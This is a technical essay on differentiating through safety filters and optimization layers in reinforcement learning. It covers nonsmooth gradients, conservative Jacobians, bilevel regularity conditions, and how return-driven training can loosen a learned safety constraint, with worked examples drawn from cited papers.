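Automatic differentiation does not stop at a kink. It returns a number, and the number depends on how someone wrote the program. With $\mathrm{relu}(z)=\max(z,0)$, here are two ways to write the same cap:

$$u_1-\mathrm{relu}(u_1-1)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\mathrm{relu}(1-u_1).$$

Standard libraries set the slope of relu at zero to 0. At $u_1=1$, backpropagation therefore gives slope 1 for the first program and slope 0 for the second.

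Both answers belong to the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of the derivatives at nearby smooth points and all weighted averages of those limits. For the cap, this set is the interval from 0 to 1. At the corner of the box, it contains every diagonal matrix with entries between 0 and 1.

Backpropagation can also return a value outside this set. The first program minus the second is zero for every $u_1$, so the only correct slope is 0, but backpropagation returns 1 at the kink. *Nonsmooth Implicit Differentiation for Machine Learning and Optimization* (Bolte, Le and colleagues, 2021) shows an error of this kind in a real library. The paper models what backpropagation returns with a conservative Jacobian, a set of matrices that only has to give the right total change when integrated along a path. An isolated wrong value is allowed because it doesn't change the integral. A conservative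 Jacobian agrees with the ordinary one at almost every point.

Their main theorem extends implicit differentiation to functions with kinks. Suppose the solution $z$ satisfies $F(u,z)=0$, and the conservative Jacobian of $F$ consists of pairs $[A\;B]$, where $A$ corresponds to $u$ and $B$ to $z$. If every such $B$ is invertible, the matrices $-B^{-1}A$ form a conservative Jacobian of the solution. Stochastic gradient descent with shrinking steps then converges to Clarke critical points from almost every starting point, provided it stays bounded. This convergence result applies to a broad class of functions that covers nearly all neural networks.

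Whether a filter's kink meets the condition depends on how one writes the KKT conditions. The background used the product $\lambda\,(b-a^\top\bar u)=0$, which leaves a row of zeros when both factors vanish, so $B$ is not invertible. The equation $\min(\lambda,\;a^\top\bar u-b)=0$ has the same solutions. For a normal $a$ of length 1, it gives at the kink

$$B=\begin{bmatrix} I & -a\\ (1-t)\,a^\top & t\end{bmatrix},\qquad 0\le t\le 1.$$

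The determinant is 1 for every $t$, so the condition holds. The resulting derivative is $I-(1-t)\,aa^\top$, which is the projection's usual Jacobian at $t=0$ and the identity at $t=1$. The kink therefore causes no problem here, and looks singular only because of the product form.

Outside the condition, training can go badly wrong. Bolte and colleagues minimized $(x-s_1)^2+4(y-s_2)^2$, where an inner linear program sets $s$ to $(3,5)$ if $-3x+y+2$ is positive and to $(0,0)$ if it is negative. On each side of the line $-3x+y+2=0$, $s$ is constant, so gradient descent moves toward it. But $(3,5)$ lies on the negative side and $(0,0)$ on the positive side, so the target changes every time the path crosses the line. Training settled into a loop of non-critical points. This happened with both libraries they tried, and the loop persisted under small changes to the problem.

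Their other example fails even without a kink. The inner problem minimizes $\|s-F(u)\|^4$, whose solution is $s=F(u)$, and the outer objective is then an ordinary quadratic. The fourth power makes the inner curvature zero at the solution, so it cannot be inverted. Gradient ascent traced a tangled curve resembling the Lorenz attractor, a well-known example of chaos. A projection onto a fixed set avoids both failures because it minimizes a squared distance, which has constant curvature and a single solution that cannot jump.

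### Why a moving constraint can enlarge a gradient

A fixed projection never moves two actions further apart. Let raw actions $u$ and $v$ execute as $\bar u$ and $\bar v$. Since $\bar u$ is the closest safe action to $u$, the vector $u-\bar u$ makes no acute angle with a step from $\bar u$ to $\bar v$, and the same holds with the roles reversed. Adding the two inequalities gives

$$\|\bar u-\bar v\|^2\le(u-v)^\top(\bar u-\bar v)\le\|u-v\|\,\|\bar u-\bar v\|,$$

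so $\|\bar u-\bar v\|\le\|u-v\|$. The Jacobian can therefore shrink a gradient but not enlarge it. The same is true of every matrix in the Clarke set at a kink.

This bound covers changes to the raw action only. Take the constraints

$$u_2\le0\qquad\text{and}\qquad u_2\ge0.01\,u_1-b.$$

Two safety constraints can have nearly parallel boundaries that meet at $(100b, 0)$, where $b$ is the constraint limit. With $b=0.01$, the raw action $(3,0)$ executes as the corner $(1,0)$. Raising $b$ by only 0.001 moves the executed action by 0.1, to $(1.1,0)$. If the reward has slope 2 in $u_1$, the gradient on $b$ is 200, while the gradient on the raw action is zero. Both regularity conditions hold at this corner because the constraint normals are independent, though barely, and each multiplier is 200, well above zero. The derivative is correct, so there is no reason for the software to issue a warning.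 If $b$ comes from a network or depends on earlier states, the factor of 100 also multiplies the gradients passed back through $b$.

Obstacles can make a safety filter arbitrarily sensitive to an agent's position. *Constructive Safety Control* (2024) gives an example in which a mobile agent moves near two obstacles whose layout depends on a parameter $D$. The filter's sensitivity to position is at least $D/(1-D)$. This lower bound is 1 at $D=0.5$ and 99 at $D=0.99$, and at $D=1$ the sensitivity is unbounded.

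Agrawal, Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Reformulations of Quadratic Programs for Lipschitz Continuity*, adapt a classic counterexample by Stephen Robinson. Their program finds the shortest $u$ with $u_1\ge1$ and $u_1+x_1u_2\ge1+x_2$. For positive $x_1$ and small positive $x_2$, the solution is $(1,\;x_2/x_1)$. Its slope in $x_2$ is $1/x_1$, which grows without limit as $x_1$ approaches zero and the normals of the two constraints line up. In a companion example, the safe set briefly shrinks to a line as a parameter passes through zero, and the solution jumps from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$. Mestres and colleagues prove that a filter with a single input avoids this behavior if its constraints are linear and can all be satisfied strictly.

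A single curved constraint can also make the derivative arbitrarily large. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (Zhao, Mo and colleagues, 2026) uses the constraint $x^2+y^2\le1$ with an inner problem that maximizes $y$. This can be read as a limit on total speed where $x$ is already fixed. The solution is $y=\sqrt{1-x^2}$, whose slope is about $-100$ at $x=0.99995$ and grows without bound in magnitude as $x$ approaches 1.

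Agrawal, Lee and Panagou fix this by projecting onto a ball inside the safe action set. The ball is the largest that fits around a fallback action, which is always safe and varies smoothly with the state. The result is Lipschitz without any independence condition and has a closed formula, but the set of permitted actions is smaller. In the nearly parallel example with $b=0.01$, a fallback action of $(0,\,-0.005)$ leaves a ball of radius about 0.005, and the raw action $(3,0)$ executes at a speed of about 0.005 instead of 1. A better fallback action would allow a larger ball, but no large ball fits near the tip of a narrow wedge.

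### When the solver is only nearly right

Solvers stop at some tolerance $\varepsilon$, so their solutions can be slightly off. A small error in the solution usually means a small error in the gradient away from a kink, but Zhao and colleagues show that the gradient error can be large near one.

In their example, the unconstrained solution of the inner problem is $y=100$, and the constraint is $y\le100\,x$. Just below $x=1$, the constraint is active and the solution has slope 100. Just above, it is inactive and the slope is 0. For two such values of $x$ that differ by only $\varepsilon/100$, a solver that returns $y=100$ with multiplier 0 is within tolerance at both. They conclude that no continuous estimator can approximate the gradient accurately everywhere. That conclusion is less impressive than it sounds, since no continuous function can follow a gradient that jumps. The example is more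 useful than the lemma because it shows that an answer within tolerance may not be enough to determine which constraints are active.

Practical layers therefore use a rule of thumb to decide which constraints are active. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, 2026) counts a constraint as active if its remaining slack is smaller than its multiplier. The lemma doesn't cover this rule, because the rule switches abruptly, but a solver error can still make it give the wrong slope. Just below $x=1$, where the true solution is $100-\varepsilon/2$, a solver may return $100-\varepsilon$ with multiplier 0. The slack then exceeds the multiplier, so the rule treats the constraint as inactive and gives a slope of 0 instead of 100.

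Zhao and colleagues respond with smoothing. They shift every limit by a random amount of up to $\rho$ and train on the average over these shifts, which doesn't require knowing which constraints are active. The chance of an ambiguous case is then at most of order $m\varepsilon/\rho$ for $m$ constraints. For the cap at 1 with $\rho=0.1$, the average slope falls steadily from 1 at $u_1=0.9$ to 0 at $u_1=1.1$. About half the shifts loosen the limit, so a safety filter would first have to tighten it by $\rho$. Smoothing also changes the gradient only near the kink, so a raw action of 3 still receives no gradient in $u_1$.

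### Singular and infeasible problems

Early optimization layers could fail outright. In *Beyond NaN*, Wong, Kinsey and colleagues (2022) studied networks that output the constraint matrix and searched for inputs that made it singular. The solver then returned NaN, the floating-point code for an undefined result. In some of their tasks, this also happened during ordinary training, without an attacker.

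Their defence raises the matrix's small singular values until the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest, is at most a chosen bound. This stopped the failures, and training also improved, perhaps because the gradients were steadier. But the layer now solves a slightly different problem. The two nearly parallel constraints above have a condition number of about 200, and a bound of 100 would move their corner from $(1,0)$ to about $(0.5,\,-0.0025)$. That point is safe under the original constraints, but the method doesn't guarantee that it will be.

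The layers of 2026 handle such cases better. *dOPT* (Yang, Magoon and colleagues, 2026) replaces the problem at its solution with a simpler one that has the same derivative, even at the tip of a cone, where the boundary has no single normal. On the paper's largest test with second-order cones, which describe limits on a vector's length, the two competing layers stopped with errors on nearly every instance. The method still assumes strict complementarity and an accurate solution, so it does not remove ordinary kinks.

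An infeasible problem, such as one that requires both $u_1\le1$ and $u_1\ge2$, has no solution to differentiate. *ELASTIC ODYN* (Papatheodorou, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) allows constraint violations but adds a penalty of $s^2/(2\gamma)$ for a violation of size $s$. For a small $\gamma$, the solution in this example is near $u_1=1.5$. Unlike most layers, this one can therefore return a gradient when the problem is infeasible, and an engineer can add the violations to the training loss.

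This derivative belongs to the relaxed problem. Applied to the single cap $u_1\le1$, the elastic solution for a raw action above the cap is

$$\bar u_1=\frac{1+\gamma u_1}{1+\gamma},$$

with slope $\gamma/(1+\gamma)$ instead of 0. At $\gamma=0.01$, a raw action of 3 executes as about 1.02, and about 1% of the missing gradient gets through. The learner gets back a little of what the projection erased, because the filter is now a little unsafe. In one of their robot experiments, Papatheodorou and colleagues set $\gamma$ to $5\times10^{-7}$, at which almost nothing would leak. They also allow a user to keep chosen constraints hard, which is sensible for the safety rows as long as those do not conflict with each other.

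They checked their gradients against about 800 numerical estimates and found mean relative errors below $3.4\times10^{-6}$, even for infeasible problems. However, they kept an estimate only if the active constraints stayed the same during the check, so the test does not measure accuracy where the active constraints change.

Control engineers also soften safety constraints to gain regularity, at some risk to safety. *Power System CBFs* (2026) proves that a softened filter is Lipschitz. In the simplest case, the filter corrects part of each violation and leaves the rest as slack. *Advanced safety filter based on SOS Control Barrier and Lyapunov Functions* (2024) warns that slack variables may compromise the safety guarantee.

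One can also keep the executed action exact and relax only the derivative. Linghu and colleagues solve the original program, then differentiate a smoothed version in which penalties replace the constraints. For the cap, with their smoothing parameter at 0.01 and the smallest penalty they allow, the slope is 1 at the kink, 0.5 at $u_1=1.04$ and about 0.02 at $u_1=3$. Beyond the cap, the slope approaches its true value of 0 as the smoothing parameter shrinks, which they prove under both regularity conditions. The robot stays within its limit, but the policy update uses the slope of the smoothed filter instead of the one the robot runs.

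A problem's optimal value is often easier to differentiate than its solution. For example, half the squared distance from a raw action to a fixed safe action set has the gradient $u-\bar u$, which is continuous even at the corner of a box. *The adjoint state method for parametric definable optimization without smoothness or uniqueness* (Bolte, Pauwels and Traoré, 2026) gives a valid formula for the value's derivative in much harder problems, including some with several solutions.

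### Do kinks matter if they have measure zero?

A common defence of using these gradients despite the kinks is that kinks have measure zero, so a raw action drawn from a continuous distribution lands on one with probability zero. Networks with many ReLU units also have many kinks, and they train well.

When the projection is fixed and the raw actions are randomly spread, ignoring the kinks does not bias the average gradient, because the executed action is a Lipschitz function of the raw action. Bolte, Pauwels and Vaiter (2022), in *Automatic differentiation of nonsmooth iterative algorithms*, prove a similar result for unrolled solvers. If every solver step brings points closer together by a fixed factor, the derivatives of the iterates converge to the derivative of the solution for almost every parameter. They also show that with a momentum method the derivatives can diverge even when the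 solver converges quickly.

But raw actions are not always randomly spread. Engineers sometimes set a policy's last layer to zero so that it starts by proposing no motion. If a filter then forbids reversing, coded as $\mathrm{relu}(u_1)$, the policy starts exactly on the kink in every state. The library uses a slope of 0 there, so $u_1$ never receives a gradient from the reward. Training can also drive raw actions towards a kink, as it did in the earlier run with the reward's peak outside the safe set. A penalty on the correction would pull them all the way onto it.

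Gradients can also be unreliable near points where the derivative is undefined. For example, if $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the derivative of the solution $\sqrt{1-x^2}$ is undefined only at $x=1$. Its mean is $-1$, but its variance is infinite, so a learner that samples $x$ will occasionally receive a very large gradient.

The defence fails for jumps. If a learner shifts the distribution of a parameter across the point where the solution jumps from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)$, more samples fall on the far side and the average executed $u_2$ rises. The derivative at each sample omits this effect, so drawing more samples does not recover it. The endless loop that Bolte and colleagues found in 2021 has the same cause, since their inner solution jumps only on a single line, which also has measure zero.

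## Instability when the constraint is learned together with the policy

In most of the examples so far, an engineer fixes the constraint and training moves only the raw action. Some systems train the constraint as well, which makes training a bilevel problem. An outer learner adjusts parameters $x$ (here not the state), and an inner problem takes those parameters and returns a solution $y^*(x)$:

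$$\min_x\;F(x)=f\big(x,\,y^*(x)\big),\qquad y^*(x)\in\arg\min_{y\in Y(x)} g(x,y).$$

For a safety filter, $y$ is the executed action, $g$ is half its squared distance from the raw action, $Y(x)$ is the safe action set, and $f$ is the negative of the return. The gradient of $F$ is called the hypergradient:

$$\nabla F(x)=\nabla_x f+\Big(\frac{\partial y^*}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}\nabla_y f.$$

Training a policy through a fixed filter has this form, with the policy's parameters as $x$. There, $x$ affects only the raw action, and a projection never moves two actions further apart. This guarantee no longer holds when the learner also controls $Y(x)$. With the two nearly parallel constraints in the previous section, a small change in one limit moved the executed action by a hundred times that amount.

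The constraint is part of the outer problem when a network represents the barrier function, when training tunes the filter's margin or its gain $\alpha$, or when a learned safety critic (an estimate of future danger) determines which actions the filter allows. The trained parameters then set $a$ and $b$ in $a^\top u\ge b$, so they affect the return through the executed action. The designer still has to decide whether the return's gradient may update these parameters.

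### A jump and a kink

Let the inner problem minimize $xy$ over $-1\le y\le 1$. The solution is $y=-1$ for positive $x$ and $y=1$ for negative $x$, and at $x=0$ every $y$ in the interval is a solution. So the solution jumps at $x=0$ and has zero derivative everywhere else. A filter could behave like this if, instead of projecting, it executed the action a learned safety critic rated least dangerous, and the critic were linear in the action with slope $x$. When $x$ is near 0, a tiny change in the critic could then switch the action from one extreme to the other, such as from steering hard left to steering hard right.

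*Accelerated Fully First-Order Methods for Bilevel and Minimax Optimization* (2024) uses the mirror image of this problem, with the outer objective $x^2+y$. With the signs above, this objective is $x^2+1$ for negative $x$ and $x^2-1$ for positive $x$. Suppose the learner starts at $x=-0.5$ and subtracts a tenth of the gradient at each update. The hypergradient is $2x$, so each update moves $x$ a fifth of the way to 0, and the objective approaches 1. Crossing zero would lower the objective to about $-1$, but the derivatives on the left don't reflect this drop. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* (2023) gives a similar example in which the outer objective has no stationary point, and notes that this can also happen when $y$ is unconstrained.

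Projecting $x$ onto $y\le1$ instead gives $\min(x,1)$, the capped speed from the previous section, which has a kink at $x=1$ but no jump.

### Regularity everywhere or almost everywhere

Convergence proofs for bilevel methods often assume that the inner problem is well behaved at every value of the outer parameters. *On the Nature of Regularity Assumptions in Bilevel Optimization* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines three such conditions: linear independence, strict complementarity and the second-order sufficient condition. The second-order condition requires the Lagrangian to curve upwards in the directions that the active constraints leave free. A projection onto a convex set described by convex constraints always satisfies it.

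Jiang and colleagues consider an assumption weak if a small random change to the inner problem makes it hold with probability one, and strong if, for some problem, no sufficiently small change makes it hold. By this test, assuming that the conditions hold at every $x$ is strong, while assuming that they hold at almost every $x$ is weak.

Their counterexample for strict complementarity is in effect a speed limit:

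$$\min_y\;(y_1-x)^2+y_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_1^2+y_2^2\le1,\qquad 0\le x\le2.$$

This projects the raw action $(x,0)$ onto the unit disc. At $x=0$ the raw action is inside the disc and the constraint is inactive. At $x=2$ the solution is $(1,0)$ and the constraint is active with a positive multiplier. In between, at $x=1$, the constraint becomes active with a multiplier of zero, so strict complementarity fails. Slightly changing the disc or the objective moves this point to another $x$ but cannot remove it.

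They also prove a general version: if independence and strict complementarity hold at every $x$ in a connected region, and the inner feasible sets are bounded, the same constraints stay active along any continuous path of solutions. But a useful safety filter leaves some actions alone and corrects others. A projection filter that does both during training cannot satisfy the conditions everywhere, so a convergence proof that assumes they hold everywhere does not apply to it.

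The weaker assumption is easy to satisfy. In one of the paper's examples, strict complementarity fails for every $x$ between 0 and 1, but a small random shift of the limits and the objective reduces the failures to a single point. The same kind of shift would help the policy in the previous section that starts exactly on a kink in every state. But if the shift tightens the limit, the raw action falls outside the safe action set and still receives no gradient.

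The fact that failures occur only on a set of measure zero is less reassuring when training moves the constraint, because a continuous path from one side of a surface to the other has to cross it, however thin the surface is. Gradient descent takes discrete steps and will usually step over the exact failure point, but it is still affected by what changes there. Jiang and colleagues describe three possible consequences.

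**The multipliers can jump.** Suppose the inner problem maximizes $y$ subject to $y\le1$ and $y\le x$. For $x<1$, the second limit has multiplier 1 and the first has 0. For $x>1$, these values swap. At $x=1$, any two nonnegative multipliers that sum to 1 are valid. The solution $\min(x,1)$ remains continuous, so the jump mostly matters to a learner that uses the multipliers as a training signal.

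**The solution can have a kink.** This happens when strict complementarity fails and the inner objective is strongly convex, as in the speed limit.

**The solution can jump.** Without strong convexity, the inner problem may have several local minimizers, and the one the solver has been following may disappear. One of their examples minimizes $\tfrac12y_1^2-2y_2^2+xy_2$ with $y_1$ between $-1$ and 1 and $y_2$ between 0 and 1. For small positive $x$, both $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are local minimizers. At $x=0$ the first becomes a saddle point, and a solver following it has to move to the second. Projection onto a safe action set can jump like this only if the set is nonconvex. Suppose a robot chooses its next position directly and must not land inside a disc. As the proposed landing point moves down through the centre, the nearest permitted point jumps from the top of the disc to the bottom.

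The derivative may exist near a failure point but still be hard to compute. Jiang and colleagues show that the usual hypergradient formulas become unreliable throughout a neighbourhood of each such point. One formula needs a list of the active constraints, which a solver with finite precision may get wrong. The other uses the product form of complementary slackness and requires inverting a matrix that becomes singular at the failure point. For the problem of minimizing $y^2$ subject to $y\le x$, the determinant of this matrix has absolute value $2|x|$, which is zero at the failure point $x=0$.

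The width of the unreliable neighbourhood depends on the solver. Suppose $x$ is positive, so the true slope of the solution is 0, and the solver returns $y=0$ with a multiplier of $\varepsilon$ instead of 0. The product formula then gives a slope of

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+2x}.$$

At $x=\varepsilon$ this is one third, which is badly wrong, but at $x=1000\,\varepsilon$ it is 0.0005. An accurate solver therefore makes the neighbourhood narrow. For a kink like this, the "min" form of the conditions from the previous section also avoids the shrinking determinant, although using it still requires judging whether the constraint is active.

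### Convergence under weaker assumptions

Several recent methods are designed to work without regularity at every point. In *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, Solla and Royset (2026) handle constrained convex inner problems that need not be strongly convex. They add a small multiple of $\|y\|^2$ to the inner objective, which selects a single solution, and they smooth the constraints. For ordinary inequality constraints, the smoothing replaces each hard limit with a steep quadratic penalty. Their algorithm samples gradients at nearby points, and its main regularity conditions need to hold only at the point it converges to.

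The first of these changes turns the jump in the earlier example into a ramp. Adding $\tfrac{\beta}{2}y^2$ to $xy$ and keeping the hard limits on $y$ gives $y=-x/\beta$ whenever $|x|\le\beta$. With $\beta=0.01$, the slope on the ramp is $-100$. The learner that started at $x=-0.5$ reaches the ramp after 18 updates, and the next update moves it to about $x=10$. The derivative now reflects the drop in the objective, but only in a narrow band, where it is too large for a fixed step size. The second change allows some violations, as the softened filters in the previous section do.

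Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity*, allow inner objectives that are flatter than a quadratic at the minimum, growing like the distance from it to some power $p\ge2$. In one example, the inner problem minimizes $\tfrac14y^4-y\sin x$, so $y^*=(\sin x)^{1/3}$, which has infinite slope at $x=0$. The outer objective is $y^3$, which equals $\sin x$ at the solution and is therefore smooth. Their theorem relies on the outer objective being flat enough to cancel the steepness of the inner solution, so it doesn't cover the chaotic example in the previous section, which combined a fourth-power inner objective with a quadratic outer one. Their bound on the computation needed to reach a gradient of size $\epsilon$ is of order $\epsilon^{-5p+6}$, up to logarithmic factors. This is $\epsilon^{-4}$ for a strongly convex inner problem ($p=2$) and $\epsilon^{-14}$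 for $p=4$.

Wu and colleagues study inner problems without constraints, which limits the theorem's use for filters. Solla and Royset point out that *Set Smoothness Unlocks Clarke Hyper-stationarity in Bilevel Optimization* (2025) has the same limitation. That paper places a smoothness condition on the whole set of inner solutions instead of requiring a single solution. *Select-then-differentiate* (2026) covers the case where there are many inner solutions and the outer learner may choose the one that is best for the outer objective. It proves that, under a growth condition on the inner problem, the outer objective is continuously differentiable wherever that choice is unique. Where several solutions tie for best, the outer objective can have kinks. In one example, the inner solutions form a circle that varies smoothly with the outer parameter, yet the outer objective has infinitely many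 kinks that accumulate at zero.

The inner problem can also be an entire reinforcement learning run. In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026), the outer parameters define the reward and the constraint, and the inner problem trains a policy to maximize that reward subject to that constraint. There may be several optimal policies, and the set of them may change abruptly with the outer parameters. Saxena and Aggarwal therefore define the outer objective as the expected loss of the policy returned by a fixed, randomized training algorithm, so they don't have to differentiate the optimal policy.

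To differentiate this expectation, they replace each reward or constraint value used in training with the outcome of a weighted coin flip. A value $v$ with $|v| \le A$ becomes $+2A$ with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac{v}{4A}$ and $-2A$ otherwise. For example, with $A=1$, a reward of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and $-2$ with probability 0.375, so its mean is still 0.5. The outer parameters now affect training only through the coin-flip probabilities, so the learner can use the gradient of the log-probabilities, much as the sampled policy gradient does, without differentiating through the training updates.

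Reaching an error of $\epsilon$ at both levels takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-8}$ interactions with the environment, up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error multiplies the number of interactions by about 256. The policy also satisfies the constraint only approximately and in expectation, which is a much weaker guarantee than a filter that checks every action can give.

### The incentive to loosen

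All of these methods look for a stationary point of the outer objective. If the outer objective is the return, finding one may make the system less safe.

By the earlier formula, the executed action moves with an active limit $b$ at the rate $a/\|a\|^2$. If $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the reward at the executed action, the reward changes with the limit at the rate

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial b}=\frac{\nabla r^\top a}{\|a\|^2}.$$

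The vector $a$ points into the safe action set. If the reward increases in the direction out of the set, $\nabla r^\top a$ is negative, so gradient ascent lowers $b$ and loosens the constraint. This happens for any active constraint that reduces reward, whatever its purpose. For a normal of length 1, the gradient on $b$ equals the component that the filter's Jacobian removes from the gradient on the raw action.

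We can continue the earlier run, whose reward peaks at $(3,0)$, from where it got stuck and let training adjust the cap too, with the same step size of 0.1.

| Update | Raw $u_1$ | Cap | Executed $u_1$ | Slope of the reward | What the gradient moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1775 | 1 | 1 | 2 | the cap |
| 1 | 1.1775 | 1.2 | 1.1775 | 1.82 | the raw action |
| 2 | 1.3598 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | the cap |
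| 3 | 1.3598 | 1.38 | 1.3598 | 1.64 | the raw action |
| 4 | 1.5238 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 1.62 | the cap |

The cap and the raw action are updated alternately until both approach 3. Every derivative in the table is correct, and training converges to the best possible reward. But if the cap was at 1 to keep the robot from hitting a wall, the robot now drives into it.

A reward that penalizes collisions could eventually push the cap back. But the critic can learn about the penalty only after the filter has become loose enough to allow collisions, which defeats much of the filter's purpose. The penalty would also have to be the right size, the same difficulty Pham and colleagues had with penalties.

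Training on the return can also tighten a constraint. In the run with the reward's peak at $(0,0)$, a trainable cap would fall from 1 towards 0 and bring the executed action to the peak, which it could not reach under the fixed cap. This is an advantage of learning the limit, but in both runs the cap changes in response to the reward, not the danger.

The incentive is less harmful if training can adjust only how fast the robot approaches the edge. A barrier filter has $b=-\alpha h$, so when the reward pushes against the constraint, training on the return raises the gain $\alpha$. A higher gain lets the point robot approach its round obstacle faster but doesn't move the edge of the circle. If the robot holds each velocity for a hundredth of a second, the filter keeps it outside the circle for any gain up to 100. A designer can therefore train the gain on the return within a bound, as long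 as the barrier function is valid and stays fixed.

### Separate losses and frozen filters

If the safety boundary must be learned during training, the obvious precaution is to keep the return out of the boundary's loss. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) trains a barrier function alongside the policy. One part of the policy update raises the reward, and another searches for the state where the policy does worst under the current barrier's safety condition and adjusts the policy there. The barrier has its own adversarial objective, built from the conditions a valid barrier must meet.

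*Joint Differentiable Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (2022) keeps the bilevel form but holds the definition of unsafe fixed. Its inner problem searches for a barrier certificate for the current policy, and the certificate must be negative throughout a given unsafe region. The outer learner can influence which certificate the search finds, but it can't shrink the unsafe region to earn more reward.

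Another option is to change the outer objective. Saxena and Aggarwal describe an application that infers an unknown constraint from expert demonstrations. The outer learner chooses the constraint under which the best policy matches the expert, so loosening a limit that the expert respects does not improve its objective.

*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents Dyna-SAuR, a system that uses both a separate loss and a frozen filter. The filter is a neural network that outputs one linear constraint on the action in each state. The filter and the control policy train separately, with one fixed while the other trains. During control training, the critic takes raw actions as input, and the learner subtracts the size of the filter's correction from the reward. No gradient of the return reaches the filter's parameters.

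The filter trains inside a learned model of the system's dynamics. It receives a reward of 1 for each step on which the system remains safe and within the region where the model is reliable. Leaving that region or reaching an unsafe state costs 100 and ends the episode. A filter with only this reward has the opposite incentive, to reject nearly everything. Eisele and colleagues therefore train it to maximize

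$$Q^{\mathrm{SF}}(s,w)-c\,\|w\|,$$

where $Q^{\mathrm{SF}}$ is the filter's own critic, $s$ is the state, $w$ is the filter's output, and the length of $w$ sets how restrictive the constraint is. This is a deliberate incentive to loosen, with a price $c$ that the designer chooses.

The output $w$ is a vector of length between 0 and 1. Its direction gives the constraint's normal, and its length determines how much of the range of possible actions the constraint removes. For a cart whose force lies between $-1$ and 1, $w=0.25$ permits forces of at least $-0.5$, and $w=0.9$ permits only forces of at least 0.8. An earlier method had the network output the normal and the limit directly, so infinitely many outputs described the same constraint. Some outputs also put the boundary outside the range of possible actions, so that the constraint permitted either every action or none.

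Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR with ten random seeds on two simulated tasks. In one, a cart with a pole balanced on it had to reach a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker had to move forward without falling or jumping too high. Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than three comparison methods, and at most one failure per seed on the cart. Its return was the highest among the safe methods on the cart and about equal to the highest on the walker. A method with no safety mechanism had a higher return on both tasks.

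They then removed one design choice at a time:

| Change to Eisele and colleagues' system | Cart | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Network outputs the normal and limit directly | no reliable filter that allows high returns | most failures and lowest return |
| No penalty on restrictiveness | good filter, lower return | overly restrictive filter, lower return, more failures |
| Filter training starts only from ordinary starting states | more failures, slightly lower return | lower return, more failures |

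The way the network represents the constraint mattered most. Without the penalty on restrictiveness, the filter still worked on the cart but reduced reward more, as expected. More surprisingly, the walker failed more often. Perhaps a filter that rejects most actions also rejects some that would have kept the walker upright.

The last row concerns the states from which the filter's simulated training runs start. In the full system, many runs start shortly before an earlier failure, and many others start from states in high-return runs, where an overly strict filter would reduce the return most. The return therefore influences the filter through its training data, although it is not part of the filter's reward.

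None of these variants let the return update the filter directly or trained both networks at once. The ablation therefore does not measure how much the separate loss and the freezing help keep the filter from loosening. The failure counts also leave out any failures during the initial data collection, which Eisele and colleagues ran without safety constraints for 30,000 interactions with the cart and 4 million with the walker.

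## The case for training through the filter

For all its missing directions and kinks, the gradient through a fixed filter has one clear advantage: it describes the actions that the robot really carries out. Suppose the filter caps $u_1$ at 1, as before, and the value of an executed action is

$$q(u)=-(u_1-3)^2-(u_1+u_2-3)^2.$$

Without a filter, the best action is $(3,0)$. If an engineer trains the policy without the filter and adds the filter afterwards, the robot executes $(1,0)$, which is worth $-8$. But with $u_1$ limited to 1, the best choice of $u_2$ is 2, and $(1,2)$ is worth $-4$. The projection's Jacobian keeps the gradient in $u_2$, so training through the filter from $(3,0)$ raises $u_2$ to 2, which partly compensates for the limit on $u_1$.

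A critic that sees only raw actions could learn this too, but it would need data to find where $u_1$ stops mattering, and that point moves with the state. The engineer who wrote the filter already knows its derivative. *Computationally Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning for Power Systems* (Tabas and Zhang, 2021) likewise argues that without a derivative, the learner would have to treat the filter as "an uncertain influence whose behavior must be estimated from data".

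Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*, measured the benefit on a simulated car with a target speed of 30 metres per second that has to keep a safe distance from a car ahead doing 16. A network trained with penalties for unsafe behaviour but no filter had an average cost of 640.3 over five random starting states, and adding a projection afterwards raised the cost to 818.2. A network trained through the projection had an average cost of 258.3, slightly better than model predictive control, which plans ahead at every step and took about nine times as long to run.

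The gap is large, but the penalized network was a weak baseline, since it broke the constraint and still had more than twice the safe network's control cost. The experiment also compares training through the filter only with adding it after training, not with leaving it in the environment during training. The task probably suited the projection as well. With the car's single control input, an active constraint removes the whole gradient on the current raw action, but the best safe acceleration is often the largest one the filter allows. Training through the filter also took 11 seconds per pass instead of 0.03.

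### From OptLayer to a corrected gradient

Pham and colleagues made their OptLayer fully differentiable in 2017 so that later work could train through it. Their own experiments never used the derivative. They trained a simulated six-joint arm with trust region policy optimization, a sampled-gradient method, and compared four ways of learning from the filter's corrections over 7,000 episodes:

| Executed action | What the learner records | Episodes to an average reward of 700 |
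|---|---|---|
| raw | raw action and its reward | 5,350 |
| corrected | raw action and the reward that followed | 4,950 |
| corrected | corrected action and its reward | never |
| corrected | raw action with a penalty for its violation, then corrected action with the full reward | 3,250 |

The arm never collided in any of the three filtered versions. The fastest of these took 5 hours 48 minutes, compared with 7 hours 53 minutes without a filter, even though the filter added 4 milliseconds to each step. Its extra speed came from a penalty and a second update, so OptLayer's best result is not evidence for backpropagating through the filter.

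Pham and colleagues suspect that the failure in the third row occurred because the corrected actions were too far from the raw ones to represent the policy. The learner was raising and lowering the probability of actions that the policy had not sampled.

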